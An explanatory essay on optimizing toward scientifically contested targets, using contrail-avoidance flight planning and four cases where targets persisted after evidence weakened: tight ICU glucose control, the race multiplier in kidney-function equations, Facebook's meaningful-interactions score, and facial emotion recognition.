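# Optimizing toward objectives whose underlying science is still contested

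## What it means to optimize a quantity that science may revise

Some automated systems are built to maximize or minimize a quantity that scientists still disagree about. They may disagree about how to measure it, what causes it, or what the word for it means. Examples include warming from aircraft contrails and the biodiversity of a landscape. A ministry that awards grants by formula can face the same problem, but software makes the choices faster and applies them more widely.

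Planning flights to avoid contrails is a good example of optimizing a quantity that science may revise. Contrails are ice clouds that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air. They trap heat leaving the Earth, and by day they also reflect sunlight back to space, so most warm the planet and some cool it. An aircraft can often avoid making one by flying a little higher or lower. In early 2025, American Airlines tried this on eastbound flights from the United States to Europe, using planning software from Flightkeys. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes how the planner worked.

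For each candidate route, the software adds up costs in dollars, such as fuel, delay and overflight charges. For the trial, the team added a contrail charge. A machine-learning model forecast the probability that a flight through a patch of air would leave a contrail visible to satellites. The team multiplied this probability by the average warming for that latitude, season and time of day, which came from simulating a year of flights in a contrail model called CoCiP. They divided the result, in joules per metre flown, by 3.36 trillion joules per tonne to convert it to tonnes of CO2-equivalent (tCO2e), which express other kinds of warming as an amount of CO2. The software then charged $50 per tonne and selected the route with the lowest total cost.

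A competent scientist could dispute several steps in that chain, and the route that comes out depends on them.

### The parts of such a system

The *objective*, or *target*, is the quantity that a system's designers want it to minimize, maximize or hold within a range. The flight planner's objective is the total dollar cost, including the contrail charge. An *optimizer* is whatever selects actions by their score on the objective, such as the planner's route search, a neural network or an agency following a formula. A *scientific model* is a set of assumptions and equations that predicts the outcome of an action, such as how much heat results from flying at a given altitude and hour.

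A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. The planner needs one because nobody can measure how a single flight changes the world's temperature. Borella, Boucher and colleagues (2024) point out in *The importance of an informed choice of CO2-equivalence metrics for contrail avoidance* that the effect disappears in the climate's own variability. Sankar and colleagues also judged that existing models' warming estimates for individual contrails were not yet well validated, so they built their forecast mainly around whether a contrail forms at all. But a planner that only counted contrails might prevent the cooling ones and leave the planet warmer. To address this, the team used the averaged warming figures and, partly for the same reason, chose flights that mostly cross the Atlantic at night, when contrails only warm.

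### Four places where a dispute can sit

People can disagree about the measurement, the causal model, the rule that combines several effects into one number, or the concept itself. One example of each:

- Measurement: satellite detection software misses many contrails once they spread and merge with natural cloud, according to Sonabend-W, Geraedts and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints on net radiative forcing confirm aviation contrail warming*.
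- Causal model: for flights over the Americas, CoCiP gives 30.2 gigajoules of cooling from reflected sunlight per kilometre flown, whereas Sonabend-W and colleagues estimate 17.3 from satellite data.
- Combining rule: in about a tenth of the reroutings that Borella and colleagues examined, metrics with a 100-year horizon showed climate damage that metrics with a 20-year horizon did not.
- Concept: two ecologists with the same complete species list for a valley can disagree about whether swapping one rare orchid for three common weeds raised its biodiversity.

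A rule for expressing different warming effects in one unit is a *climate metric*, and the 20-year and 100-year versions are both in use.

Keeping these apart is useful because they call for different remedies. Better instruments help with measurement. Independent lines of evidence help with the causal model and can also show that a dispute is smaller than it looks. The two cooling figures above are far apart, but once the heat that contrails trap is included, CoCiP gives a net warming of 27.5 gigajoules per kilometre and the satellite analysis gives 33.7, with a 95% interval (20.8 to 47.8) that contains CoCiP's number. No instrument will settle the argument about the orchid, so a team that mistakes it for a measurement problem will buy sensors and get more precise data, but still have the same disagreement.

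### Noise, model uncertainty and values

Random noise is the scatter that remains even when the model is right. If the contrail forecast gives a 30% chance for a stretch of air, a contrail still either forms or does not, so the forecast can look badly wrong on a single flight. These errors average out over many flights, and Sankar and colleagues found that the forecast matched the observed contrail rate well in every group of flights in their trial.

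*Model uncertainty* means not knowing which of several scientific models is right. If CoCiP overstates daytime cooling, averaging over thousands of flights will not remove that error. A system can therefore cope well with noise without providing evidence that its model is right. *Impact of Forecast Stability on Navigational Contrail Avoidance* (2025) simulated routes planned from weather forecasts made 8 to 24 hours ahead. The routes still cut contrail warming by 80–90% when the researchers rescored them against a later reconstruction of the weather. This result is encouraging about weather noise, but the test kept the same contrail model, and the paper warns that it "in no way provides affirmative evidence" that the forecasts are accurate enough to benefit the climate.

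The right model may also be missing from the candidates. Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, treat this as a separate layer of uncertainty, beyond randomness within a model and doubt about which model to use. This is a real concern for contrails because most models take too much computation to run inside a flight planner, and comparing the remaining few will not reveal a mistake they all share.

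People can also disagree about values. Borella and colleagues considered a hypothetical case in which every flight that formed a contrail over the North Atlantic in 2019 had avoided doing so but emitted 1% more CO2. The warming from that year's traffic would then be 28% lower in 2039, 19% lower in 2069 and 13% lower in 2119. Two people could accept all three figures and still disagree about how much the rerouting was worth, because one cares most about the next two decades and the other about the next century. More data would make the percentages more precise but would not settle how much weight to give 2039 relative to 2119.

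Value judgements of this kind are often hidden in a technical setting. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a calculation reduces the weight of future harm, and climate economists designing cost-effective policies typically use 4–5%. Borella and colleagues note that using the standard metric with a 20-year horizon amounts to a rate above 10%, and they call the choice of metric "ultimately a political decision". An engineer who changes the horizon in the code from 100 years to 20 makes that decision, perhaps without noticing.

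### Weights, expected value and regret

Suppose a planner can keep a flight on its original route, which produces a contrail, or send it on a detour that avoids the contrail but emits an extra 2 tonnes of CO2. Under model A, the contrail warms as much as 10 tonnes of CO2, while under model B, its warming and cooling cancel out.

| Action | Warming if A is right | Warming if B is right | Expected warming at even weights | Largest regret |
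|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the route | 10 t | 0 t | 5 t | 8 t |
| Take the detour | 2 t | 2 t | 2 t | 2 t |

A probability weight is how likely someone thinks a model is to be right. The *expected value* of an action is the weighted average of its outcomes across the models. With even weights, the detour is better, with an expected warming of 2 tonnes against 5 for keeping the route. If model A gets a weight of 10%, keeping the route has an expected warming of 1 tonne and becomes the better choice.

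*Regret* is the gap between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved if the true model had been known. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* describes it as the nearness of an action to the optimum in each possible state of the world. Keeping the route when A is right results in 10 tonnes where 2 were possible, a regret of 8. Regret is calculated without weights, so the last column stays the same whatever anyone believes about A and B. For anyone who can accept 2 tonnes, the detour is also a *robust choice*, meaning an action that does acceptably well under every model taken seriously.

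The example also shows how to calculate the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. At even weights, a study that settled whether A is right would let the planner detour only when it is. This would reduce the average from 2 tonnes to 1, so the study is worth 1 tonne per flight. A weaker study could only move the weight on A to somewhere between 30% and 70%. Because the detour is better at any weight above 20%, that study would never change the choice and is worth nothing for this decision.

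All of this is easy once someone has supplied the weights. Under *deep uncertainty*, people do not know, or do not agree on, which models to use or what probabilities to give them. For instance, it is hard to say whether three contrail models that share most of their equations should count as three separate models or as one. Some analysts would assign probabilities anyway, because readers given none will make up worse ones. Others think an invented 50% does more harm than giving no number. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the policy research organization RAND, uses a wider definition that includes disagreement about how to value outcomes. The narrower definition suits a designer better, because evidence can in principle reduce disagreement about models but not about values.

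### Why optimizing makes it worse

People use shaky estimates all the time without much harm. A traveller who reads that her flight's contrail warmed the planet by roughly 10 tonnes has learned something vague and possibly wrong, and she probably does nothing about it. An optimizer compares a great many candidate routes and returns the one with the best score. Some routes score well because they are good, and others because the model happens to err in their favour. Picking the top score collects both kinds, so a model that is right on average over all routes can be too optimistic about the routes it leads the planner to choose. (Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse; Goodhart's law is the related warning about proxies.)

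Adding everything up in one currency also removes a safeguard, because the planner's cost function treats $500 of fuel and $500 of contrail warming the same, even though the contrail figure is much less certain. The airline knows its fuel bill to the dollar, but estimates of the warming effect of all the world's contrails run from 33 to 189 milliwatts per square metre in an assessment that Borella and colleagues cite, a nearly sixfold range.

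Scale adds another risk. If pilots guessed for themselves where contrails would form, their mistakes would differ and partly cancel, but flights that follow one forecast share its mistakes. In August 2026 the British government launched Operation Blue Skies, a 30-month programme that uses Google's AI forecasts to steer traffic over the eastern North Atlantic. *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths* (McDermott, 2026) reports that about 10,000 flights should pass through the airspace during the tests and that air traffic controllers will tell hundreds of them to change altitude by up to 2,000 feet. In the American Airlines trial, dispatchers could ignore the contrail plan, and they released it for only 15.4% of eligible flights. That made the experiment harder, but it also limited the effect of any error in the forecast. Blue Skies is a trial too, and its 20 to 40 test days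 a winter limit the damage a shared mistake could do, but a permanent scheme using the same forecast would not have that limit.

An optimizer's errors can also go unnoticed if people evaluate it with the model it optimizes. In the American Airlines trial, satellites recorded 62.0% less contrail per kilometre on the 112 flights that flew the contrail plan as intended than in the control group. The team also reports 69.3% less warming, but it calculated that figure by multiplying the observed contrails by the same CoCiP averages that the planner had used, so any error in those averages would affect both the plan and its evaluation. The satellite result is much better evidence, but the software used to evaluate the trial was a version of the software that had labelled the forecast's training data. Contrails too faint for it to detect would therefore be missing from both the training data and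 the trial results.

### The designer's tasks

Someone who has to build such a system, or judge one, can take the work in this order.

1. Locate the dispute. Is it about the measurement, the causal model, the combining rule or the concept?
2. Check whether it changes the action. Borella and colleagues compared nine climate metrics and found that they usually agree on whether to reroute a flight, while differing widely on how much good it does. That disagreement matters a lot to whoever reports the savings and much less to whoever plans the route.
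3. Choose a decision rule for the disputes that do change the action. Expected value and largest regret can point to different routes, as they do above when model A has a weight of 10%.
4. Limit the optimization. Sankar and colleagues set their forecast to zero east of 30°W, because their satellite could not check the results there.
5. Buy information, if a realistic result could change the choice.
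6. Decide whom to follow. Letting another party's judgement settle what the system pursues, whether an expert body's or an overseer's, is *deference*, and it needs an answer for the day the experts split or change their minds.
7. Plan for revision. *Lock-in* is a system's continued pursuit of a target after the evidence for it has weakened or reversed. The flight planner's 100-year horizon, its $50 price and its table of CoCiP averages are all just numbers in a cost function, and somebody needs the authority to change them and a date on which to look.

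## Cases in which systems kept pursuing a discredited target

Hospitals, laboratories and technology companies have kept using targets for years after the evidence for them weakened. Four cases are well documented: a blood-sugar range for intensive care patients, a race multiplier in the formula for kidney function, Facebook's score for "meaningful social interactions", and software that reads emotions from faces. The science behind them failed to different degrees. Only the blood-sugar range was tested in a large randomized trial, and even that did not fully settle the dispute.

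### Tight blood-sugar control in intensive care

Critically ill people often have high blood sugar, even if they have never had diabetes, and those with very high levels are more likely to die. Lowering the sugar with insulin might therefore save lives, or the sugar might only be a sign of how sick they are. Van den Berghe and colleagues tested this on 1,548 ventilated patients in a single surgical unit in Leuven, Belgium (*Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients*, 2001). Staff gave one group enough insulin to keep their blood sugar at 80–110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), about the normal range. The other group got insulin only when their blood sugar rose above 215 mg/dL, with a target of 180–200. Deaths in intensive care fell from 8.0% to 4.6% with the lower target. The benefit came from patients who stayed more than five days, among whom deaths fell from 20.2% to 10.6%.

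The trial took place in an intensive care unit unlike the average hospital's. Robert Wachter, a hospital physician in San Francisco, noted in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* (2009) that two-thirds of the patients were recovering from heart or chest surgery and that the unit had one nurse per patient, while most American units have one for every two. The American Diabetes Association and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign still recommended tight glucose control, "based largely on 1 trial", according to *Benefits and risks of tight glucose control in critically ill adults* (2008).

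The range was then built into software. *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control* (Juneja, Roudebush and colleagues, 2009) describes a program called GlucoStabilizer, which two American teaching hospitals used on 4,588 intensive care patients in 2006 and 2007. A nurse enters a blood-sugar reading, and the program subtracts 60 and multiplies the result by a factor for the patient's insulin sensitivity. The factor starts at 0.02, so a reading of 200 gives a first dose of 2.8 units an hour. The program came preset with the 80–110 target, an hourly test and an alarm at 55 minutes.

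The program did well by its own standards. 97.5% of patients reached the target range and then stayed in it 73.4% of the time. But 4.25% had at least one episode of severe hypoglycaemia, meaning blood sugar so low (below 40 mg/dL) that it can injure the brain. Juneja and colleagues measured how fast patients reached the range, how long they stayed there and how often they fell too low. They did not measure survival, although the range was meant to improve it.

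Missing a target can also lead people to build a better system for reaching it. Shulman, Finney and colleagues (2007), in *Tight glycaemic control*, followed 50 patients in a London unit whose software aimed for the same range but kept them in it for a median of only 23.1% of the time. They suggested continuous monitoring with automated dosing. Around the same time, investigators at other hospitals stopped two large trials early, partly because severe hypoglycaemia occurred in 17.0% of the tightly controlled patients in one and 9.8% in the other.

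The main test was NICE-SUGAR, a trial in 42 hospitals with most of its patients in Australia and New Zealand. In *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 6,104 patients to a blood glucose target of 81–108 mg/dL or to one of 180 mg/dL or less. Web-based algorithms guided the insulin in both groups, so the trial compared two targets for much the same kind of system. After 90 days, 27.5% of patients with the lower target had died, compared with 24.9% of the others, which is one extra death for roughly every 38 patients. Severe hypoglycaemia affected 6.8% of patients with the lower target and 0.5% of the others.

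Blood sugar levels in the two trials' looser groups seem too close to explain why tight control appeared to reduce deaths in Leuven and increase them in NICE-SUGAR. Leuven's looser group got insulin only above 215 mg/dL and NICE-SUGAR's got it above 180, but their actual levels differed much less. Leuven's group averaged about 153 in the mornings, and NICE-SUGAR's averaged 144 over the whole treatment. Leuven's unusual patients and staffing, or chance in a single unit, may explain more.

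Later evidence has cast doubt on whether tight glucose control increases deaths. *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled patient records from 20 trials with about 14,000 participants. In-hospital mortality was 27.3% with tight control and 26.8% without (risk ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.07). Severe hypoglycaemia was more than three times as common with tight control, and no subgroup benefited. The claim that tight control saves lives has failed, and since that was the whole case for the target, it seems fair to call the target refuted.

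The case against tight blood glucose targets is still disputed. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported on a 2018 analysis by Hersh and colleagues of two hospitals whose insulin-dosing software still offered a target of 80–110 mg/dL between 2010 and 2015, alongside a looser one of 90–140. Clinicians chose the tighter target for 951 of 1,809 patients. Within 30 days, 4.3% of those patients died, compared with 9.2% of the rest, and a gap remained after statistical adjustment. Severe hypoglycaemia was rare in both groups. This is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because clinicians chose the target for each patient and may have chosen the tighter one for those more likely to survive. The analysis leaves open the possibility that poor insulin dosing, rather than the tight target itself, caused the harm in NICE-SUGAR. Hersh and colleagues called for a new trial and did not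 advise departing from the guidelines.

#### How long the target lasted

American intensive care units kept pursuing tight blood sugar control for years after the NICE-SUGAR trial discredited it. Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care*, studied 353,464 admissions to 113 American units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had blood sugar in the tight range on their first day. That share then rose slowly, by a relative 1.7% each quarter, a pace that would bring it to a little over 25% by 2009. After NICE-SUGAR, it did not change through the end of the data almost four years later.

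Practice did loosen somewhat. In the same data, the share of patients with low blood sugar fell by 22.4% immediately after NICE-SUGAR, so doctors seem to have become more careful at the bottom of the range. *Glucose management and inpatient mortality* reports that the surgical unit at Yale-New Haven Hospital adopted a target of 80–110 mg/dL in 2006 and widened it to 80–150 a year later, well before NICE-SUGAR. The hospital's other units moved from 90–130 to 120–160 in 2010. Niven and colleagues also used a rough measure, the most extreme reading on a patient's first day. Patients whose blood sugar was normal without insulin counted as tightly controlled, which is presumably how 17.2% qualified before the target existed. The flat line is therefore good evidence about patients' blood sugar but weaker evidence about each unit's target.

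Australia and New Zealand mostly avoided the problem. In *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2013) examined 176,505 patients in 49 units and found that none of the units practised tight control, before or after NICE-SUGAR. Patients' average first-day blood glucose went from about 143 to 145 mg/dL. In an earlier survey, though, 41% of units there had said they used tight control for at least some patients. The gap between belief and practice was even wider in a German study that Kaukonen and colleagues cite, where 65% of units believed they kept sepsis patients under tight control, but 6% of the patients were in the range.

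When people carry out a policy by hand, they often do it badly, which protects patients if the policy is wrong. Automating the policy with software like GlucoStabilizer removes much of that protection.

The American correction changed the blood glucose target but kept the software. *Guidelines on Glycemic Control for Critically Ill Children and Adults* (Jacobi, Honarmand and Bircher, 2024) presents the Society of Critical Care Medicine's current recommendations, which suggest a range of 140–200 mg/dL for adults rather than 80–139 mg/dL, to reduce hypoglycaemia. They also favour protocols with explicit decision-support tools.

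### The race multiplier in kidney-function estimates

Doctors assess kidney function by the filtration rate, the volume of blood the kidneys clean each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. An equation turns the creatinine level, age and sex into an estimated rate, or eGFR.

From 1999 the standard American equations also adjusted for whether the patient was Black. For Black patients, the widely used version of the first equation multiplied the result by 1.212, and its 2009 successor multiplied it by 1.159. The adjustment was originally based on data in which Black participants had higher measured filtration rates on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. The study behind the first equation had 1,628 participants, of whom 197 were Black. Researchers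 guessed, with little direct evidence, that greater muscle mass explained the difference.

Laboratories programmed the equation into their reporting systems, and many printed two results on every report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. The multiplier then affected access to kidney transplants, a use its inventors had not designed it for. In the United States, an adult can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when estimated kidney function falls to 20 or when dialysis begins, and waiting time strongly affects who gets a kidney. A white patient whose estimate is 18 before any adjustment for race qualifies. For a Black patient with the same unadjusted estimate, the 2009 equation gives 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so that patient can't start accumulating time until the unadjusted figure drops to about 17.3 or dialysis begins.

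Kidney function usually declines slowly, so a patient can take a long time to lose those few points. In a 2021 study of 1,658 Black patients with kidney disease, Leila Zelnick and colleagues estimated that the patients would have reached the threshold a median of 1.9 years earlier without the multiplier.

Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for muscle mass, and that a yes-or-no question makes no sense for people of mixed ancestry. Individual hospitals began to drop the multiplier, including Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston in 2017. A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race in September 2021. The national transplant network barred race-based estimates in July 2022, about five years after the first hospitals acted and 23 years after the first equation.

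Nobody had shown that the pattern in the original data was false. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, compared it with the old one against measured filtration in 2021:

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
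| 2021 equation, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation's errors, measured in millilitres per minute and scaled to a standard body size, are similar in size for both groups but opposite in direction. An estimate that is too low gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to cut the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. How to distribute those errors is partly a question of fairness, which filtration data cannot answer. This target was disputed and then replaced. Inker and colleagues also found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate, so better measurement could reduce the errors without settling how to distribute them.

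Here the optimizer was an institution following a formula that laboratory software calculated. The correction was unusual because it was retroactive. From January 2023 the transplant network required hospitals to search their waiting lists for Black candidates whom the multiplier had delayed, and to apply for the lost waiting time on their behalf. About 21,000 candidates received a median credit of 1.7 years. The policy led to an estimated 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings.

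The credit still reached fewer than a third of eligible candidates. A hospital had to produce evidence, such as an old laboratory result, that the patient would have qualified earlier, and such results may be in another clinic's files or may not exist. The credit also went only to people on the waiting list, so it could not help patients who had died waiting or whom no doctor had ever referred.

### Facebook's score for meaningful social interactions

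In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour posts that started conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research suggesting that connecting with people we care about can be good for our well-being, while passively reading or watching may not be. David Ginsberg and Moira Burke, who worked at Facebook, had summarized that research a month earlier. In one experiment they described, students who spent ten minutes just reading Facebook were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends. Burke's own work with Robert Kraut linked personal messages and comments, especially from close friends, to improvements in well-being.

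The company also had a business reason. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 show that it was worried about a decline in comments and other interactions during 2017.

The ranking software predicted how likely each user was to react to a post and added up points for the expected reactions. It could not measure well-being or whether a conversation was meaningful. According to the *Journal*, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. An angry comment earned as many points as a kind one. To use invented probabilities, a family photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a long comment would score 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A political insult with a 5% chance of each would score 0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55, about three times as much.

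The company's own researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards attacks, and one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Staff proposed removing the part of the formula that rewarded posts likely to travel through long chains of resharing. Facebook did this for civic and health content in 2020. An internal memo recorded that Zuckerberg did not want to extend the removal to other content if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, the measure under criticism.

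Facebook initially gave the angry emoji five times the value of a like, then lowered its weight in steps until it reached zero in September 2020. The *Washington Post* reported from internal documents that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were as active as before. That suggests the extra weight on anger had brought the company very little benefit.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before social media. Its executives accused the *Journal* of selecting documents to fit a story, and pointed out that the company had made the change while expecting people to spend less time on the site. The point about divisions is fair, since the leaked research shows which posts the formula promoted and does not measure how much angrier it made anyone. But a formula can be bad without having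 caused political polarization. In 2021, more than three years after the launch, the company began to give predicted comments and shares less weight for political content.

Meanwhile, the psychological evidence had weakened. Patti Valkenburg and colleagues reviewed 40 surveys in 2022 and found that most of the associations did not support the idea that active use goes with well-being and passive use with distress. A 2024 meta-analysis of 141 studies by Rebecca Godard and Susan Holtzman found mostly negligible associations. Philippe Verduyn and Ethan Kross, who had helped to establish the distinction, proposed an extended version in which the effect depends on what people post and read, and on who they are. Surveys like these usually group all commenting together, so the narrower finding about messages from close friends may well still hold.

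The hypothesis is therefore disputed and weaker than it was in 2018, but I don't think it caused most of what went wrong.

The research Facebook cited dealt largely with personal exchanges between friends, but the formula also gave points for strangers arguing under a news story, a mismatch that better psychological research would not have fixed.

### Software that reads emotions from faces

In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues showed photographs of posed faces to people in many countries, including an isolated community in Papua New Guinea, and asked them to match each face to an emotion or a story. People agreed far more often than chance would predict. Ekman concluded that a few basic emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, each have a universal facial expression.

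That list of emotions suited engineers because a classifier needs a fixed set of labels, and this one had scientific backing. Developers collected face images, paid people to label them with the emotion they seemed to show, and trained software to reproduce the labels. Microsoft and Amazon sold the result as a cloud service, and the recruitment company HireVue analysed applicants' faces in video interviews. High accuracy on such a dataset means that the software agrees with the labellers, but it is weak evidence of what the people in the pictures felt.

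Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who started with differing views about emotion, reviewed the research in 2019 in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked whether an emotion reliably produces its supposed expression, whether the expression is specific to that emotion, and whether the pattern generalizes across cultures and situations. People scowl when angry more often than chance predicts, but Barrett put the average at under 30% of the time. People also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache.

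A small calculation shows what this does to software. Suppose an employee is angry 10% of the time, scowls 30% of the time when angry, and scowls 10% of the time otherwise. In 1,000 moments there are 30 angry scowls and 90 others, so a program that detects every scowl perfectly and reports anger is wrong three times out of four. A better camera would not help. (Only the 30% has any basis in research, and a lower rate of other scowls would make the program look better.)

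Defenders of the theory answered that Barrett and colleagues had tested too narrow a version of it. In a companion article, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued that expression is much richer than six prototypes and that people can distinguish more than twenty emotions when researchers include the voice, posture and subtler faces. In 2021 Cowen and colleagues used software to examine 6 million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar contexts around the world, such as weddings or fireworks. This is evidence for some universality. However, human raters had supplied the training labels for that software too, and the context doesn't establish what a person feels, since someone can smile at a wedding while miserable.

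Serious researchers disagree about the theory, but there is much less support for the commercial claim that software can tell what a person feels from their face. Even the richer account given by the theory's defenders does little to support a product with six or eight labels.

The harm is hard to measure because employers and vendors rarely publish the decisions they made with these scores. Lauren Rhue gave some indication of it in 2018 by running official photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and one did so even when the players smiled to a similar degree.

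Some vendors withdrew voluntarily. HireVue said in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire emotion inference from its general face-analysis service, citing the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of "emotions". Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions from their faces or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. One reason given in its preamble is that expressions vary across cultures, across situations and even within one person. The preamble lists the main shortcomings of such systems as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, which correspond to the three tests Barrett and colleagues had applied.

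The ban applies mainly where an employer or a school has power over the people such software is used on. If the science is as weak as the preamble says, it is just as weak when applied to shoppers, but a shop can still use the software on its customers, subject to privacy law and to the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

### Why the targets stayed

| Target | Optimizer | Standing of the target | Who could change it |
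|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar of 80–110 mg/dL | Hospital staff and dosing software | Refuted as a way to save lives | Each hospital or unit |
| Kidney estimate with a race multiplier | Transplant system following a formula | Disputed, then replaced | Laboratories, and the transplant network for its own rules |
| Meaningful social interactions | Ranking software | Supporting hypothesis disputed and weakened | One company |
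| Emotion labels for faces | Learned classifiers and the firms using them | Theory disputed, commercial use poorly supported | Each vendor, then lawmakers |

The target persisted partly because it was a software default. A nurse using GlucoStabilizer did not have to choose 80–110 mg/dL each morning, and the publication of a new trial did not change the program's settings. *Trends in practice of blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2015) followed seven Dutch units and found that blood-sugar patterns shifted after NICE-SUGAR, but shifted more often after the units rewrote their own guidelines. By contrast, *IMPACT OF TRIALS ON CLINICAL PRACTICE* reports that doctors at a London hospital stopped using an expensive sepsis drug when a new trial appeared and the drug left the market. Insulin remained available, and no manufacturer could withdraw a blood-sugar target.

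Incentives are an uncertain explanation for hospitals' use of tight glucose control. Wachter argued that quality measures had turned one striking trial into a standard before anyone could repeat it. Bratzler, who worked on the national surgical measures, replied in a comment on the Society of Hospital Medicine page that the only national measure he knew of concerned heart surgery. It asked for blood glucose of 200 mg/dL or less, a looser target than even the control group's in NICE-SUGAR. He added that some private insurers had pushed measurement much further. The national rules therefore probably did not force hospitals into tight control, though local schemes may have. The incentive at Facebook is clearer, because a proposed fix to the metric had to avoid reducing it.

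No single group was responsible for the multiplier in the kidney equation. Researchers published the equation, thousands of laboratories ran it, and the transplant network based a threshold on the results. Each could reasonably treat the multiplier as someone else's responsibility until a task force took it on. Missing records then limited what could be corrected. If a system stores only its final scores, its operators canneasily work out later whom a bad formula harmed. Keeping the raw inputs and the version of the formula lets them rerun every decision.

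None of the four targets seems to have come with an expiry date. Guidelines are revised slowly, and the American critical care society's 2024 recommendations replaced a set from 2012. Any procedure for changing a target needs a scheduled review, which would at least have forced someone to defend the old number. Starting slowly also helps. The American College of Physicians' *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015) describes a commentary that advised hospitals to phase in new practices gradually and, where possible, wait for several good trials. When a new practice works, though, patients go without it in the meantime.

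### Why these cases give no failure rate

These four failures are not enough to conclude that targets based on contested science usually fail. The cases are included because they went wrong and somebody documented it, and targets that turned out to be sound rarely get a case study. Nobody has counted all the systems that pursue a contested quantity, so the four might come from a population of ten or of ten thousand.

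The count is also too low and hard to correct. NICE-SUGAR needed 6,104 patients to detect a difference of 2.6 percentage points in deaths, and most targets are never tested in a trial that large. A formula that does slightly more harm than good could be used for decades without anyone noticing.

The same problem affects the causes, since defaults, incentives and missing review dates are also common in systems with good targets. Finding them in four failures does not show how much they contribute. A proper test would compare targets that people abandoned quickly with targets they kept despite equally strong evidence against them. The Dutch units and the London sepsis drug provide a small part of that comparison, and they suggest that local protocols and the ability to withdraw a product matter. But both examples come from hospitals and may not apply to a company's ranking formula.

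## Which disputes about contrail warming change a flight's route

For many disputes, the designers of a flight planner can change one assumption, run the planner again and see whether the route changes. This is easier than the large randomized trial it took to find out whether the blood-sugar target was wrong. It shows the designers which disputes they need to follow, though not who is right. Most disputes about contrails change the estimated benefit of a detour, but few change whether the aircraft should take it. The main scientific exception is the humidity forecast.

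### How contrails form and why avoiding them costs fuel

Jet exhaust contains water vapour and fine particles, mostly soot. When it mixes with very cold air, the vapour condenses on the particles and freezes, forming a contrail. Whether this happens depends largely on temperature, and how long the ice lasts depends on humidity. In drier air the contrail disappears within minutes. In *ice-supersaturated* air, where relative humidity with respect to ice is above 100%, the crystals keep growing, and the contrail can last 10 to 15 hours and spread until it looks like natural cirrus.

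A contrail's daytime cooling is stronger over dark ocean than over bright cloud or snow, so where it drifts affects whether it warms or cools overall. Borella and colleagues used a 2019 dataset of 477,923 North Atlantic flights, 55% of which formed contrails. Four-fifths of the contrail-forming flights had a net warming contrail, and the warming contrails added 23 times as much energy as the cooling ones removed.

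Airlines already fly close to their cheapest route, so moving away from it usually burns more fuel. In *Concept of risk-aware contrail avoidance strategies*, Borella, Steer and colleagues (2026) simulated a flight from New York to London in March 2024. Its cheapest route ran through humid air and left a contrail that they valued at 128 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Flying below the humid air cut this to 2 tonnes and burned half a tonne (1.0%) more fuel, which added about 1.6 tonnes of CO2. Many disputes do not affect the route because trades this lopsided are common among the strongest contrails.

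### From a humidity forecast to a temperature

The planner first needs to know where the ice-supersaturated air will be. Weather forecasts predict this poorly, partly because forecasters have few humidity measurements from cruising altitude. *Impact of Forecast Stability on Navigational Contrail Avoidance* scored forecasts of humid regions on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Fresh forecasts scored about 0.4 against a later reconstruction of the weather, and the score fell by about 0.1 with each extra day of lead time. The reconstruction itself scored about as low against measurements taken aboard airliners.

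Much of the error comes from forecasts that put a real humid region in slightly the wrong place. More than 90% of the points where aircraft measured ice-supersaturated air were within an hour's flight of such a region in the reconstruction, though an hour's flight is roughly 900 km, which is a loose standard for a near miss. The study's planner had to leave at least 90 minutes between altitude changes, so a detour often covered the humid air even when the aircraft reached it earlier or later than forecast. Many detours also went down into air too warm for contrails to form, and forecasters predict temperature much better than humidity.

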